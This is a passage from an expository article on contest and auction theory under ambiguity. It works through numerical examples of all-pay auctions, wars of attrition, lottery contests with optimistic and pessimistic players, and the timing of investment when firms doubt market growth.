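*b*(*v*) = *v* · *G*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *G*(*z*) d*z*.

In *Auction design with ambiguity*, Baik and Hwang (2021) use a different method to derive the same bid, which they credit to Stong. Replacing *G* with the true distribution *F* gives the Bayesian bid.

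For example, suppose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so *F*(*v*) = *v*, and players regard every distribution *vᵃ* with *a* between 1 and 2 as possible. The worst case is *G*(*v*) = *v*², the distribution of the higher of two random draws from *F*, so a maxmin player bids as if it faced the stronger of two randomly chosen rivals. Bids change from *v*²/2 to 2*v*³/3.

| Player's value | All-pay bid, Bayesian | All-pay bid, maxmin |
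|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

The two bids cross at a value of 0.75. Players with lower values bid less than they would in the Bayesian equilibrium, and players with higher values bid more. Stong proves that this pattern is general.

The reason is how many rivals a player expects to have values close to its own. Bidding slightly more helps only if it overtakes a rival. Rivals' values are spread evenly under *F*, but under *G* few are low and many are near the top. Under *G*, then, a player with a value of 0.25 expects to overtake few rivals by bidding slightly more, while a player with a value of 0.9 expects to overtake many and must also allow for the higher bids of the players just below it.

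Mild ambiguity, where the worst case lies close to the truth, can raise average spending slightly, but severe ambiguity lowers it. In the example, both kinds of player spend 1/6, or 0.167, on average, because the extra bids from the top quarter exactly offset the savings from the rest. With a worst case of *vᵃ*, average spending is *a*/((*a* + 1)(*a* + 2)). This rises to 0.172 when *a* is about 1.4, returns to 0.167 at *a* = 2 and falls after that. With a worst case of *v*⁴, the strongest of four random rivals, only players with values above 0.85 bid more than Bayesians, and average spending is 0.133, a fifth less.

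The shape of the doubt matters as well as its size. Baik and Hwang also consider players who put some weight on the true distribution and, with the remaining weight, allow that anything might be true. If the remaining weight is 20 per cent, the worst case puts that fifth of rivals at the very top of the range, where no lower type can beat them. Every lower type's lowest chance of winning is then 80 per cent of its true chance, and the bidding formula makes its bid 20 per cent lower than a Bayesian's. Only the highest type still bids more, and average spending falls to 0.133. Strong players in an all-pay auction therefore bid more when they fear rivals of about their own strength, but less when they fear rivals they cannot beat.

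### The war of attrition

In the standard war of attrition model, each player sets a spending limit in advance and quits when it reaches that limit. The player with the higher limit wins. Both players spend the loser's limit, because the fight ends when the loser quits.

Consider a player who is deciding whether to hold on a little longer. Doing so costs a little more money, and it wins the prize if the rival quits in the meantime. What counts is the chance that the rival quits *now*, given that it has not quit yet. If rivals' values follow *G*, that chance is *g*(*v*)/(1 − *G*(*v*)) at the moment when type *v* is about to give up. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. Type *v* quits at the point where the value of the chance no longer covers the cost of waiting, so

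*b*′(*v*) = *v* · *g*(*v*)/(1 − *G*(*v*)).

A player in a war of attrition never does worse against a weaker rival, and may win sooner. When one distribution in the set puts more weight on strong rivals than any other, that distribution is the worst case, and the equilibrium is the same as if both players were Bayesians who believed it. In the example, the worst case is again *v*².

| Player's value | Limit, Bayesian | Limit, maxmin |
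|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.14 |

A player can reasonably set a limit of 1.40 to win a prize worth 0.9 because it rarely spends that much. Nine times out of ten the rival values the prize less and quits earlier. Money already spent is gone whether the player stays or leaves, so at each moment the player only compares the cost of waiting a little longer with the chance that the rival is about to give up.

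Every type now sets a lower limit, including the strongest. Weak types cut back by a larger proportion, as in the lottery contest. A player with a value of 0.5 cuts its limit by about half, and one with a value of 0.9 cuts it by less than a fifth. Average spending per player falls by more than a third, from 0.167 to 0.106.

The worst case doubles the density of rivals near the top, as in the all-pay auction, but here it does not make strong players fight harder. When type *v* is about to quit, the chance of outlasting the rival in the next moment depends on the number of rivals about to quit as a share of those still in the fight. Near the top, the worst case raises both numbers. Under *F* the hazard rate is 1/(1 − *v*). Under *G* that rate is multiplied by 2*v*/(1 + *v*), which is below 1 for every type below the top. So throughout the fight, a player who assumes the worst thinks its rival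 is less likely to quit than a Bayesian player would think, and has less reason to wait.

Stong's result is only that ambiguity *can* lower the limits of all types. A different worst case can raise some of them. Suppose players fear that the weaker half of the population has values between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of between 0 and 0.5, while the stronger half is as before. This distribution is also more frightening than *F*, but under it half of all rivals quit at nearly the same stage. It is worth holding on through that stage, so everyone with a value of 0.5 or more sets a limit about 0.12 higher than a Bayesian would. Limits fall for every type when the worst case lowers the hazard rate throughout.

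These figures assume that players fix their limits at the start and stick to them. In the example, a player never wants to deviate partway through, because *v*² has the lowest hazard rate in the set at every stage. With other sets of priors, the worst prior can change as the rival stays in, and a player may want to quit before reaching its own limit.

### Who pays when

For Bayesians with the distribution in the example, all four contests in the next table lead to the same average spending. This follows from the revenue equivalence theorem, which covers auctions where the player with the highest value always wins and players' values are independent. Under ambiguity, average spending differs between the contests. The first row is not strictly a contest, because losers keep their money, but it helps to show the pattern. In a "sad loser" auction, the loser pays its own bid and the winner pays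 nothing.

| Game | Who pays | Average spending, Bayesian | Average spending, maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Winner pays its own bid | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| All-pay auction | Both pay their own bids | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| War of attrition | Both pay the lower bid | 0.167 | 0.106 |
| Sad loser auction | Loser pays its own bid | 0.167 | 0.093 |

A maxmin player underestimates its chance of winning. In a first-price auction, it pays only if it wins, and it plans as if winning were unlikely, so a high bid looks cheap. In a sad loser auction, it pays only if it loses, which seems likely, so a high bid looks expensive. The all-pay auction falls between these two because the player pays the same amount either way, so its pessimism affects its bid only through which rivals it expects to beat. In the war of attrition, a player spends its full limit only if it loses, so overestimating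 its chance of losing makes a high limit look expensive.

Stong proves the main parts of this ranking. When players are ambiguity-averse, expected spending is lower in the all-pay auction than in the first-price auction under general conditions, and lower in the war of attrition than in the all-pay auction under further conditions. Under an additional condition, expected spending is also lower in the war of attrition than in the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the loser's bid and the loser pays nothing.

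Baik and Hwang also ask which rules raise the most spending when the organiser knows the true distribution and the players' priors all lie close to it. Among contests in which a player never pays more when it wins than when it loses, and in which the highest value always wins, they find that the all-pay auction raises the most. Refunding part of the winner's costs therefore leaves the organiser worse off. For example, if the organiser expects to pay a refund with probability one half, a player who thinks it will probably lose values the refund at less than the organiser expects to spend on it, so the refund costs the organiser more than it gains in effort. Baik and Hwang's real-world examples of such refunds include tax credits for successful research, which economists usually justify as a way to encourage effort.

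*Revenue Comparisons of Auctions with Ambiguity Averse Sellers* (Baik and Hwang, 2022) gives the organiser, too, a set of priors about the players' strengths, and ranks the games by the lowest average spending the organiser could expect. The order stays the same when both the organiser and the players are maxmin. The first-price auction does at least as well as the all-pay auction, which does at least as well as the war of attrition, provided that the war of attrition has an equilibrium.

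All these results assume that the players' strengths are independent, and the war of attrition looks very different without this assumption. *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction* (Krishna and Morgan, 1994) studies Bayesian players whose strengths are affiliated, which means roughly that a strong player has reason to think its rival is strong too. Under the paper's conditions, the war of attrition raises more expected spending than any other known type of sealed-bid auction. In a war of attrition, a player's costs depend on how long its rival lasts. When strengths are affiliated, a strong player expects its rival to last longer, so it expects to spend more and keep less of its advantage.

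Ambiguity and correlation between rivals' strengths push spending in the war of attrition in opposite directions, and a real contest may have both. For example, two firms that draw on the same scientific advances are likely to be strong or weak together, and neither may know the odds. Baik and Hwang show that when the organiser is ambiguity averse and the players are Bayesian, the ranking of auctions depends on which effect is larger.

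### When stronger players do not hold out longer

Both formulas assume that players with higher values bid more. This is easy to justify for Bayesians with independent types, because a higher bid raises the chance of winning and a player who values the prize more gains more from that extra chance. With ambiguity, this argument can fail even if a player's beliefs about the rival don't depend on its own value, and an equilibrium in which bids rise with value may not exist.

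A simple case shows how the argument fails. A player in a war of attrition considers two priors possible. Under the "patient" prior, the rival is certain to quit once each side has spent 8. Under the "split" prior, the rival has a 60 per cent chance of quitting at once and otherwise never quits. The player is choosing between a spending limit of 9 and one of 12.

| Player's value | Limit | Payoff, patient prior | Payoff, split prior | Worst case |
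|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 12 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Raising the limit from 9 to 12 lowers the worst-case payoff by 0.8 for a player who values the prize at 10 and by 1.2 for one who values it at 11, so the player who wants the prize more has the stronger reason not to hold out. This happens because the worst prior changes with the limit. At a limit of 9 it is the patient prior, under which the player always wins, so each extra unit of value adds a full unit to the payoff. Each extra unit adds only 0.6 at a limit of 12, where the split prior is worst and the player wins 60 per cent of the time. A Bayesian would use the same prior for both limits, so a higher value could never make a longer fight less attractive.

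This problem does not arise in the all-pay auction above. A player there pays its bid whether it wins or loses, so the rival's type affects its payoff only by determining who wins, and the worst prior is always the one that makes winning least likely. That lowest chance of winning never falls as the player bids more, so higher types still gain more than lower types from raising their bids. In the war of attrition, the payoff also depends on when the rival quits, so a prior with a high chance of victory can be the worst one if winning takes a long fight.

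The fall in limits from 1.40 to 1.14 is therefore established only for sets of priors where one distribution is the worst case at every limit. For the more general sets they use, Baik and Hwang describe the war of attrition's equilibrium only implicitly, and they assume it exists because they have no condition that guarantees it.

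## What if the doubt is about the rival's behaviour and not its strength?

So far, A has known how much a weak B and a strong B would each spend, and has been unsure only which one it faces. But A may know B's costs and the value of the prize exactly and still be unsure what B will do. An election candidate can know how much money an opponent has without knowing whether the opponent will run a negative campaign. Kelsey and Melkonyan model contests in which players are unsure only about what their rivals will do. Some of these players are optimistic rather than cautious.

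### A forecast that players only partly trust

Each player has a forecast of what its rivals will spend, and a range in which it thinks their spending must lie. It puts a weight of 1 − δ on the forecast and divides the remaining weight δ between the two ends of the range. In a lottery contest for a prize *V*, a player who spends *x* values this choice at

*V* · [(1 − δ) · *x*/(*x* + *Y*) + δ(1 − α) · *x*/(*x* + *L*) + δα · *x*/(*x* + *H*)] − *x*.

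Here *Y* is the player's forecast of the rivals' total spending, *L* is the lowest total the player thinks possible, and *H* is the highest. The degree of ambiguity, δ, measures how little the player trusts its forecast. The degree of pessimism, α, is the share of that doubt assigned to the worst case. The three terms in the brackets are the channels through which spending benefits the player, which Kelsey and Melkonyan call standard, optimistic and pessimistic.

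Suppose the prize is 100 and a player forecasts that its one rival will spend 25, but thinks anything from 5 to 100 is possible. With δ = 0.3 and α = 0.7, the player puts 70 per cent weight on the forecast, 9 per cent on the best case and 21 per cent on the worst. If it spends 25 itself, its chance of winning is 50 per cent under the forecast, 83 per cent in the best case and 20 per cent in the worst. The weighted average is 46.7 per cent, so the player values the contest at 21.7, compared with 25 if it trusted its forecast.

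Hartmann and Kelsey (2024) explain in *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity* that the same payoff follows from a set of priors. In the example, the set contains every distribution that gives the forecast a probability of at least 70 per cent. The player finds its lowest and highest expected payoffs over this set and gives the lowest a weight of α. A maxmin player is the case α = 1, and a Bayesian who trusts the forecast is the case δ = 0. Baik and Hwang's bidders had doubts of the same form about their rivals' values.

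The equilibrium concept comes from *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2013). Each player's forecast of its rivals' behaviour must be a best response for those rivals, given their own doubts. The forecast therefore turns out to be right, but players still doubt it. Lo's stricter definition allows doubt only among the rival's best responses. That would rule out doubt altogether in a lottery contest, where a player has only one best response to any given beliefs.

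Kelsey and Melkonyan assume that players forecast correctly, which may seem odd in an unfamiliar contest. They credit this objection to Alan Beggs, an editor of the journal that published their paper. They reply that keeping equilibrium works like a controlled experiment, because ambiguity is then the only change to the standard model and must cause any change in behaviour. They also expect players who keep responding to each other's last move to reach the equilibrium, but they have not proved this for contests.

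### Two equal players

In the Nash equilibrium, where neither player doubts the forecast, two equal players each spend *V*/4. Kelsey and Melkonyan prove that any ambiguity makes both spend less, however optimistic or pessimistic they are. With a prize of 100 and a range from 5 to 100, equilibrium effort is as follows.

| Degree of ambiguity (δ) | Both pure optimists (α = 0) | Both pure pessimists (α = 1) |
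|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| 0.6 | 19.7 | 17.7 |

This happens because the best-response curve is hump-shaped. Two equal players each expect the other to spend the same amount as they do, which is when an extra unit of spending is worth most. For a player who spends 25, the next unit is worth 1 if the rival also spends 25, 0.56 if the rival spends 5 and 0.64 if the rival spends 100. Moving weight from the forecast to either end of the range therefore lowers the value of spending more.

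Both players gain from this. In the second row, two pessimists each win half the time and spend 21.9 instead of 25, so each earns 28.1 on average instead of 25.

If only one player has doubts, most of the gain goes to the other. If A is a pure pessimist with δ = 0.3 and B is a Bayesian who correctly forecasts what A will do, A spends 21.8 and B spends 24.9. B wins 53 per cent of the time and earns 28.4, while A earns 24.9, almost the same as before. Kelsey and Melkonyan prove more generally that if one of two equal players becomes slightly more doubtful, both cut their effort, and the doubtful one cuts by more.

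### More than two players

With more rivals, optimism can push effort above the Nash level. Kelsey and Melkonyan give an example in which five players compete for a prize of 10, and each thinks every rival's effort will be between 0.5 and 20. The Nash effort is 1.6. Players exert more effort than this if their degree of pessimism is below 0.38, and less if it is above.

Each player in this contest competes against the combined effort of four others. At the Nash level it spends 1.6 against their 6.4, so it is well behind even though all five players are equally strong. If the four rivals spent as little as possible, their total would be 2 and the contest would be nearly even. The player's next unit of spending would then be worth 1.54, compared with 1 at the forecast total of 6.4. If the rivals spent as much as possible, their total would be 80 and the next unit would be worth only 0.12. Doubt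 raises effort when the weighted average of the two extremes, (1 − α) · 1.54 + α · 0.12, is above 1, which happens when α is below about 0.38.

The amount of doubt does not affect this threshold. Kelsey and Melkonyan show that when all players are alike, α and the range determine whether effort is above or below the Nash level, and a higher δ only moves effort further from that level. The example gives these results when δ = 0.5.

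| Degree of pessimism (α) | Effort per player | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 10.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| No ambiguity | 1.60 | 8.0 |

Five pure optimists together spend slightly more than the prize is worth. Kelsey and Melkonyan suggest that such optimism could explain why people in laboratory contests often spend more than the Nash prediction.

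Optimism raises effort only when the number of players is neither too small nor too large. In another example, the prize is 100 and each rival may spend between 5 and 100.

| Degree of pessimism (α) | Numbers of players for which effort exceeds the Nash level |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 to 16 |
| 0.2 | 4 to 14 |
| 0.3 | 4 to 12 |
| 0.4 | 5 to 9 |

When pessimism is above about 0.45, no number of players is enough. In a small contest, a player is not far enough behind for good news about its rivals to encourage it much. In a large contest, the best case is only slightly better than what the player already expects. With 17 players, for example, the Nash effort is 5.5, and in the best case rivals spend 5 each.

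Equal players who are entirely pessimistic spend less than the Nash level, however many of them there are. Each expects its rivals' combined spending to at least match its own, so a worse case can only put it further behind.

Kelsey and Melkonyan also work through a contest that mixes optimists and pessimists, with five players, a prize of 50 and a Nash effort of 8. Whatever the mix, the optimists, who have a pessimism of 0.3, spend more than 8, and the pessimists, who have a pessimism of 0.7, spend less. As pessimists replace optimists, players of both kinds spend more, because their rivals spend less in total and each player is less far behind.

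### When pessimism raises effort

All these pessimists spent less than the Nash level, but that does not mean that more pessimism always lowers effort. It shifts weight from the best case to the worst, so what matters is whether the next unit of spending is worth more against strong opposition or against weak. The two values are equal when *x*² = *LH*. Kelsey and Melkonyan show that more pessimism raises equilibrium effort if and only if

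*x* > √(*LH*).

With two players, a prize of 100, δ = 0.5 and a range from 1 to 64, √(*LH*) is 8. Two pure optimists each spend 15.4, because each puts half its weight on a rival that it could beat with almost no effort. Two pure pessimists each spend 22.0. Both figures are below the Nash effort of 25. In the table for two equal players, where √(*LH*) was 22.4, pessimists instead spent less than optimists.

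More pessimism lowers effort if the prize is small enough, or if the number of players or either end of the range is large enough. In the contest with five players and a prize of 10, √(*LH*) is 12.6, about six times the effort of even the pure optimists, so more pessimism always lowered effort there.

### Players with different prizes

Kelsey and Melkonyan also consider two players who value the prize differently. They state that under ambiguity neither player will spend more than the Nash effort of the player who values the prize more. This holds when the players value the prize equally. When they don't, one step in the proof reverses an inequality, and the result is false in general. In the table, A values the prize at 100, B values it at 25, and δ is 0.3 for both.

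| Beliefs | A's effort | B's effort |
|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Pure optimists, lowest possible effort 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.9 |
| Pure pessimists, highest possible effort 26 | 16.3 | 3.0 |
| Pure pessimists, highest possible effort 100 | 13.0 | 2.7 |

In the second row, B is far behind but imagines that A might spend only 3.5, which would make the contest close. B therefore tries harder, and A spends more to stay ahead. In the third row, A fears a rival who spends 26, which would make an easy contest close, so A tries harder while B partly gives up. Fear of a rival who spends 100, and so would be out of reach, makes A cut back as well.

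A favourite therefore responds to pessimism in one of two opposite ways, depending on the most it thinks its rival could spend. In a real contest, this limit might come from the rival's budget or a legal cap on campaign spending.

### Overrating oneself

The number of rivals also matters for players who have a single belief that happens to be wrong. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study players who think that their own effort counts for λ times as much as it really does. This is equivalent to thinking that the rivals' effort counts for only 1/λ as much, so it amounts to a belief that the rivals are weak. In the lottery contest, each of *n* overconfident players spends

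*V* · λ(*n* − 1)/(λ + *n* − 1)².

Effort rises with λ until λ = *n* − 1, then falls. With two players, overconfidence always lowers effort, because each thinks it is ahead and can relax. With more players, mild overconfidence raises effort, because each thinks it has almost caught up with the rest. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris study only values of λ above 1, but the formula also works below 1, where players overrate their rivals. With a prize of 100, the formula gives these efforts.

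| λ | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (overrates rivals) | 22.2 | 9.9 |
| 1 (correct belief) | 25 | 16 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 |

Kelsey and Melkonyan's optimists and pessimists follow the same pattern. With two players, overrating or underrating the rival lowers effort. With five, overrating rivals lowers effort, and underrating them raises it unless the bias is extreme. The five players in the last row spend a total of 125 competing for a prize of 100.

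*Confidence Management in Tournaments* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2020) studies a mistaken belief about a rival's hidden strength. An employee competes for a promotion with a new hire whose ability is private information, and the employee's prior about that ability is wrong. An employer who wants to maximize total effort does not necessarily gain by correcting the employee's prior.

### Back to hidden strength

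When only the rival's strength is in doubt, a player can fear only spending that is part of the rival's plan. If the doubt is about behaviour, two firms that know each other's strength exactly can still fear spending that neither would choose. Eichberger and Kelsey leave hidden strength aside because it needs no new equilibrium concept.

Models can also combine optimism and pessimism when a rival's strength is hidden. *Security Games with Ambiguous Beliefs of Agents* (2015) applies the same kind of partly trusted belief to rivals' types in games between defenders and attackers. *On Hurwicz–Nash equilibria of non-Bayesian games under incomplete information* proves that an equilibrium exists when players have no prior about their rivals' private information. Hartmann and Kelsey expect that adding hidden types to their model would be fairly straightforward.

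The last section's lottery contest shows which of Kelsey and Melkonyan's results still hold after the change. The prize is 100, effort costs a strong player 1 per unit and a weak player 2.25, and each type is equally common. When players know nothing about the odds, maxmin players plan for strong rivals and pure optimists plan for weak ones. These are the equilibrium efforts for two players and for five.

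| Player | Two players: strong | Two players: weak | Five players: strong | Five players: weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure optimist | 22.2 | 11.1 | 24.9 | 7.1 |
| Bayesian | 23.2 | 10.3 | 21.1 | 2.6 |
| Maxmin | 25.0 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 0 |

The two-player result does not carry over from one kind of ambiguity to the other. Ambiguity about behaviour lowered both players' efforts, while ambiguity about strength raises one type's effort and lowers the other's. The effects differ because a strong player cannot face a stronger rival and a weak player cannot face a weaker one, so neither type can imagine both a much stronger and a much weaker rival.

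Suppose some players have a middle cost of 1.5. Such a player spends 16.7 if it is sure of meeting its equal, 15.8 if it plans for a strong rival and 16.1 if it plans for a weak one. Doubt in either direction therefore lowers its effort, as it did for Kelsey and Melkonyan's equal players.

The effect of the number of rivals does carry over. With five players, maxmin players of both types spend less than Bayesians, and optimists of both types spend more. Even a strong player is at a disadvantage against four strong rivals combined, and the fear of meeting them cuts its effort by about a quarter. A weak player who expects to meet them drops out.

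## Does ambiguity make players invest earlier or later?

Most of the models so far measured racing by effort. Racing can also be measured by timing, which matters most when a firm cannot undo its investment, as with a factory that can make only one product. A firm that waits learns more about the market before investing, but a rival may get there first. Ambiguity about the market usually makes a firm wait longer, while ambiguity about when the rival will move makes it invest sooner.

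### A firm with no rival

In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (a 2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2007), Nishimura and Ozaki explain why a lone ambiguity-averse firm waits to invest. Their firm owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. Suppose the interest rate is zero and the factory costs 100. It would earn 40 this year, then either 180 in a boom or 40 in a slump next year, and nothing after that. The firm can build now, or wait and build only if there is a boom.

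If the firm waits, it always loses this year's profit of 40. In a slump, waiting also saves it 60, because next year's profit of 40 would fall 60 short of the cost of 100. The firm should therefore wait if the chance of a slump is above two thirds.

| Firm's beliefs | Value of building now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 50% chance of a boom | **50** | 40 |
| Same, but profit is 210 in a boom and 10 in a slump | 50 | **55** |
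| Maxmin, 25–75% chance of a boom | 15 | **20** |

Greater risk and greater ambiguity both make the firm wait. Greater risk makes the patent more valuable, because a firm that waits can profit from the bigger boom and avoid the deeper slump. Greater ambiguity makes the patent less valuable, but it lowers the value of building now by 35 and the value of waiting by only 20, because a slump does more harm to a firm that has already built.

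Nishimura and Ozaki then let the market change continuously. The yearly profit *x* grows at an average rate μ, with random ups and downs whose size economists call volatility, σ. A Bayesian who knows the growth rate invests when profit first reaches

*x* = β/(β − 1) · *I*(*r* − μ),

where *I* is the cost and *r* is the discount rate. The term *I*(*r* − μ) is the break-even profit, at which the expected future earnings just cover the cost. The firm holds out for more than this because investing ends its chance to wait and see. The number β depends on *r*, μ and σ, and measures how heavily the firm discounts money that arrives only after the market has grown. A payment of 1 that arrives when the market first doubles is worth 2 to the power −β today. It is the positive solution of ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ = *r*.

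A firm facing ambiguity thinks the growth rate could be anywhere between μ − κσ and μ + κσ and could vary within this range over time. The parameter κ measures the degree of ambiguity. A lone firm's worst case is always the lowest growth rate.

Suppose that investing costs 100, the discount rate and the volatility are both 10 per cent, and profit growth is 4 per cent. A Bayesian firm breaks even at a profit of 6 a year and invests at 11.1, so its premium for waiting is 5.1. A firm with a κ of 0.5 considers growth rates from −1 to 9 per cent and plans for the lowest, so it breaks even at 11 and invests at 13.1. Its premium for waiting is only 2.1, but its break-even profit is 5 higher, so it invests at a profit 2 higher than the Bayesian firm does.

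Ambiguity affects the size of an investment in the same way as its timing. In *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem*, Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2020) model a firm that can add capacity gradually, and find that it invests on a smaller scale when it faces more ambiguity.

But ambiguity can make even a lone firm invest earlier. If the firm knows the growth rate but not the volatility, its worst case is the lowest volatility, because the option to wait is worth more when profits are more volatile. In the example, a firm that is sure of a volatility of 20 per cent invests at 13.6, while a maxmin firm that thinks volatility is between 10 and 20 per cent invests at 11.1. Couanau (2019) studies this kind of ambiguity in *Ambiguity in dynamic contexts* and finds that an ambiguity-averse monopoly invests faster than a perfectly competitive market. Ambiguity also speeds up the decision in *A Class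 of Solvable Multidimensional Stopping Problems* (2019), where the payoff depends on several random processes.

Whether ambiguity makes a player act earlier or later can depend on which choice exposes the player to it. Building a factory exposes a firm to an uncertain market, so a maxmin firm would tend to wait. Accepting a job offer ends the uncertainty of searching, so a maxmin job seeker would accept sooner.

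### Two firms and two fears

A firm with a rival may lose the advantage of being first if it waits. Hellmann and Thijssen (2016), in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?*, add a second firm to Nishimura and Ozaki's model. Both firms can invest in the same technology, and the first to do so earns more until the other invests too. Firm 1 is a maxmin player who does not know how fast the market will grow, while Firm 2 is a Bayesian who knows the growth rate.

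In their numerical example, investing costs each firm 100. A firm that has invested alone earns 1.8*x* a year, where *x* is the size of the market. When both have invested, each earns *x*, and a firm that has not invested earns nothing. The discount rate, volatility and expected growth rate are the same as above.

Once one firm has invested, the other has no rival left to beat, so it faces the same problem as a lone firm. Its worst case is then the lowest growth rate. As the follower, firm 2 therefore invests when the market reaches 11.1, and firm 1, whose κ is 0.5, invests at 13.1.

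The worst case is less obvious for a firm that has gone first. Slow growth means lower earnings, which Hellmann and Thijssen call "fear of the market". But fast growth brings the rival in sooner, and this is "fear of the competitor". To see which fear is stronger, let *D*₁₀ be the leader's income per unit of market size while it is alone, *D*₁₁ its income once the rival has joined, and *X* the market size at which the rival joins. If growth is always at the lowest rate, the leader's expected earnings are worth

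*D*₁₀ · *x*/(*r* − μ) − (*D*₁₀ − *D*₁₁) · *X*/(*r* − μ) · (*x*/*X*)^β.

The first part is what the leader would earn if the rival never came, and the second is the expected loss from the rival's arrival. When the market grows by 1 per cent, the first part grows by 1 per cent and the second by β per cent. Just before the rival joins, *x* is almost equal to *X*, and further growth hurts the leader if

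(*D*₁₀ − *D*₁₁)/*D*₁₀ > 1/β,

where β takes its value at the lowest growth rate. The left side is the share of its income that the leader will lose. If this share is small enough for the condition to fail, the lowest growth rate is the worst case at every market size. If the condition holds, the worst case switches. The leader fears slow growth while the market is small, and fast growth once the market has passed a critical size and the rival is close to joining.

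In the example, the leader would lose 44 per cent of its income. The condition holds because this exceeds 1/β, which is 16 per cent when κ is 0.5. The leader's worst case is slow growth until the market reaches 8.4, and then fast growth until firm 2 joins at 11.1. The condition holds even if firm 1 considers only growth rates between 3.8 and 4.2 per cent. No single growth rate is the worst at every stage, just as no single probability explained all of developer A's choices when A could license its work to B.

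### Who goes first?

Two market sizes matter to each firm before anyone has invested. The first is the size at which it would invest if the other firm could not get in first. The second, its preemption point, is the smaller size at which it would rather go first than second. The table applies Hellmann and Thijssen's formulas to the example, using two firms with equal costs.

| κ | Growth rates firm 1 considers | Firm 1's preferred size | Firm 1's preemption point | First investment |
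|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 6.2 | 4.3 | 4.3, by either firm |
| 0.25 | 1.5% to 6.5% | 6.6 | 5.1 | 5.1, by firm 2 |
| 0.5 | −1% to 9% | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.2, by firm 2 |

Without ambiguity, both firms would prefer to wait until the market reaches a size of 6.2. But each has a reason to invest slightly before the other, so the first investment happens at 4.3, where going first is no better than going second. As firm 1's ambiguity κ increases, it needs a larger market before it wants to go first. Firm 2 can then wait longer and invest just before firm 1 would. Once κ passes about 0.48, firm 1 doesn't want to go first until the market is larger than 6.2, so firm 2 invests at 6.2, exactly as it would if firm 1 could not preempt it.

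Most of firm 1's delay comes from its fear of low market growth. A Bayesian firm certain of −1 per cent growth would have a preemption point of 6.26, compared with 6.36 for the maxmin firm. The switch to fearing fast growth explains only the remaining 0.10. It occurs at a market size that neither firm reaches before the first investment, so it matters only because firm 1 anticipates it when working out the value of leading.

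Ambiguity can also cancel a cost advantage. Without ambiguity, the firm with the lower cost always invests first in this game. Hellmann and Thijssen find that when κ is 0.5, firm 2 still invests first even if its costs are up to about 35 per cent higher than firm 1's. If they are between about 35 and 50 per cent higher, firm 1 invests first, but it has to invest earlier than it would like to stay ahead of firm 2. Above about 50 per cent, firm 1 can invest at the time it prefers.

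Higher volatility has a similar effect to higher κ, since the range of growth rates that firm 1 considers depends on both. With κ fixed at 0.5, firm 2 is no longer under pressure to preempt once volatility reaches about 9 per cent.

When both firms face ambiguity, the one facing less invests first. If both have a κ of 0.5, either may go first, and in the example the first investment comes when the market reaches 6.2, compared with 4.3 for two Bayesian firms. Their shared caution makes both better off on average. If the market really grows by 4 per cent a year, and profits are valued at the moment it reaches 4.3, two Bayesian firms can expect 11.0 each. With ambiguity, the leader can expect 23.8 and the follower 10.6, an average of 17.2.

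If only firm 1 is ambiguous, firm 2 gets the 23.8 and firm 1 gets the 10.6. The published version of the paper, Thijssen and Hellmann (2018), emphasizes that ambiguity weakens the pressure to preempt, so a firm's value can rise with its own ambiguity, and an unambiguous firm can gain from its rival's ambiguity.

Whether ambiguity makes players invest earlier or later depends on how much it lowers the value of leading compared with the value of following. Hellmann and Thijssen could not prove which value falls more, but in their numerical examples the value of leading does. Ordinary risk can have the opposite effect. Mason and Weeds (2005) show that when two firms compete to be first but each also benefits when the other invests, greater risk can raise the leader's value more than the follower's and so make the firms invest earlier.

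Firm 1 faces ambiguity only about the market. It knows firm 2's cost and how firm 2 assesses the market, so it can calculate exactly how large the market must be before firm 2 joins. It doesn't know when firm 2 will join, but only because it doesn't know how the market will grow. A maxmin firm that doubted its rival's strength directly might behave quite differently.

### When staying out is no protection

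In the patent example, a firm that did not invest was safe from a slump, but not investing may be risky if a rival's new product could take the firm's customers. Beauchêne (2019), in *Is ambiguity aversion bad for innovation?*, studies two firms that compete in research and then in the product market, without knowing the probabilities of different outcomes in that market. More ambiguity aversion makes these firms more likely to invest in research.

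An example much simpler than Beauchêne's model shows how this can happen. Two firms each earn 50 and can spend 15 on research. If both do, each has an even chance of getting the new product, and if only one does, it gets the product for certain. If the product catches on, the firm that has it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Otherwise both still earn 50. A Bayesian thinks the chance that the product catches on is 40 per cent, and a maxmin player thinks it is between 20 and 60 per cent.

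| Situation | Bayesian: research | Bayesian: no research | Maxmin: research | Maxmin: no research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival does research | 35 | **38** | **35** | 32 |
| Rival does no research | 47 | **50** | 41 | **50** |

If the rival is doing research, a firm that joins in is as likely to gain 30 as to lose 30 when the product catches on, so its expected earnings no longer depend on how likely the product is to succeed. A firm that stays out can only lose, and the maxmin player fears that the product will probably succeed. The maxmin player therefore does research to insure against that loss, while the Bayesian does not.

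If the rival is not doing research, the same doubt discourages the maxmin player, who now fears that the product will probably fail. Two maxmin players in this example could therefore end up both doing research or both doing none, whereas two Bayesians would do none.

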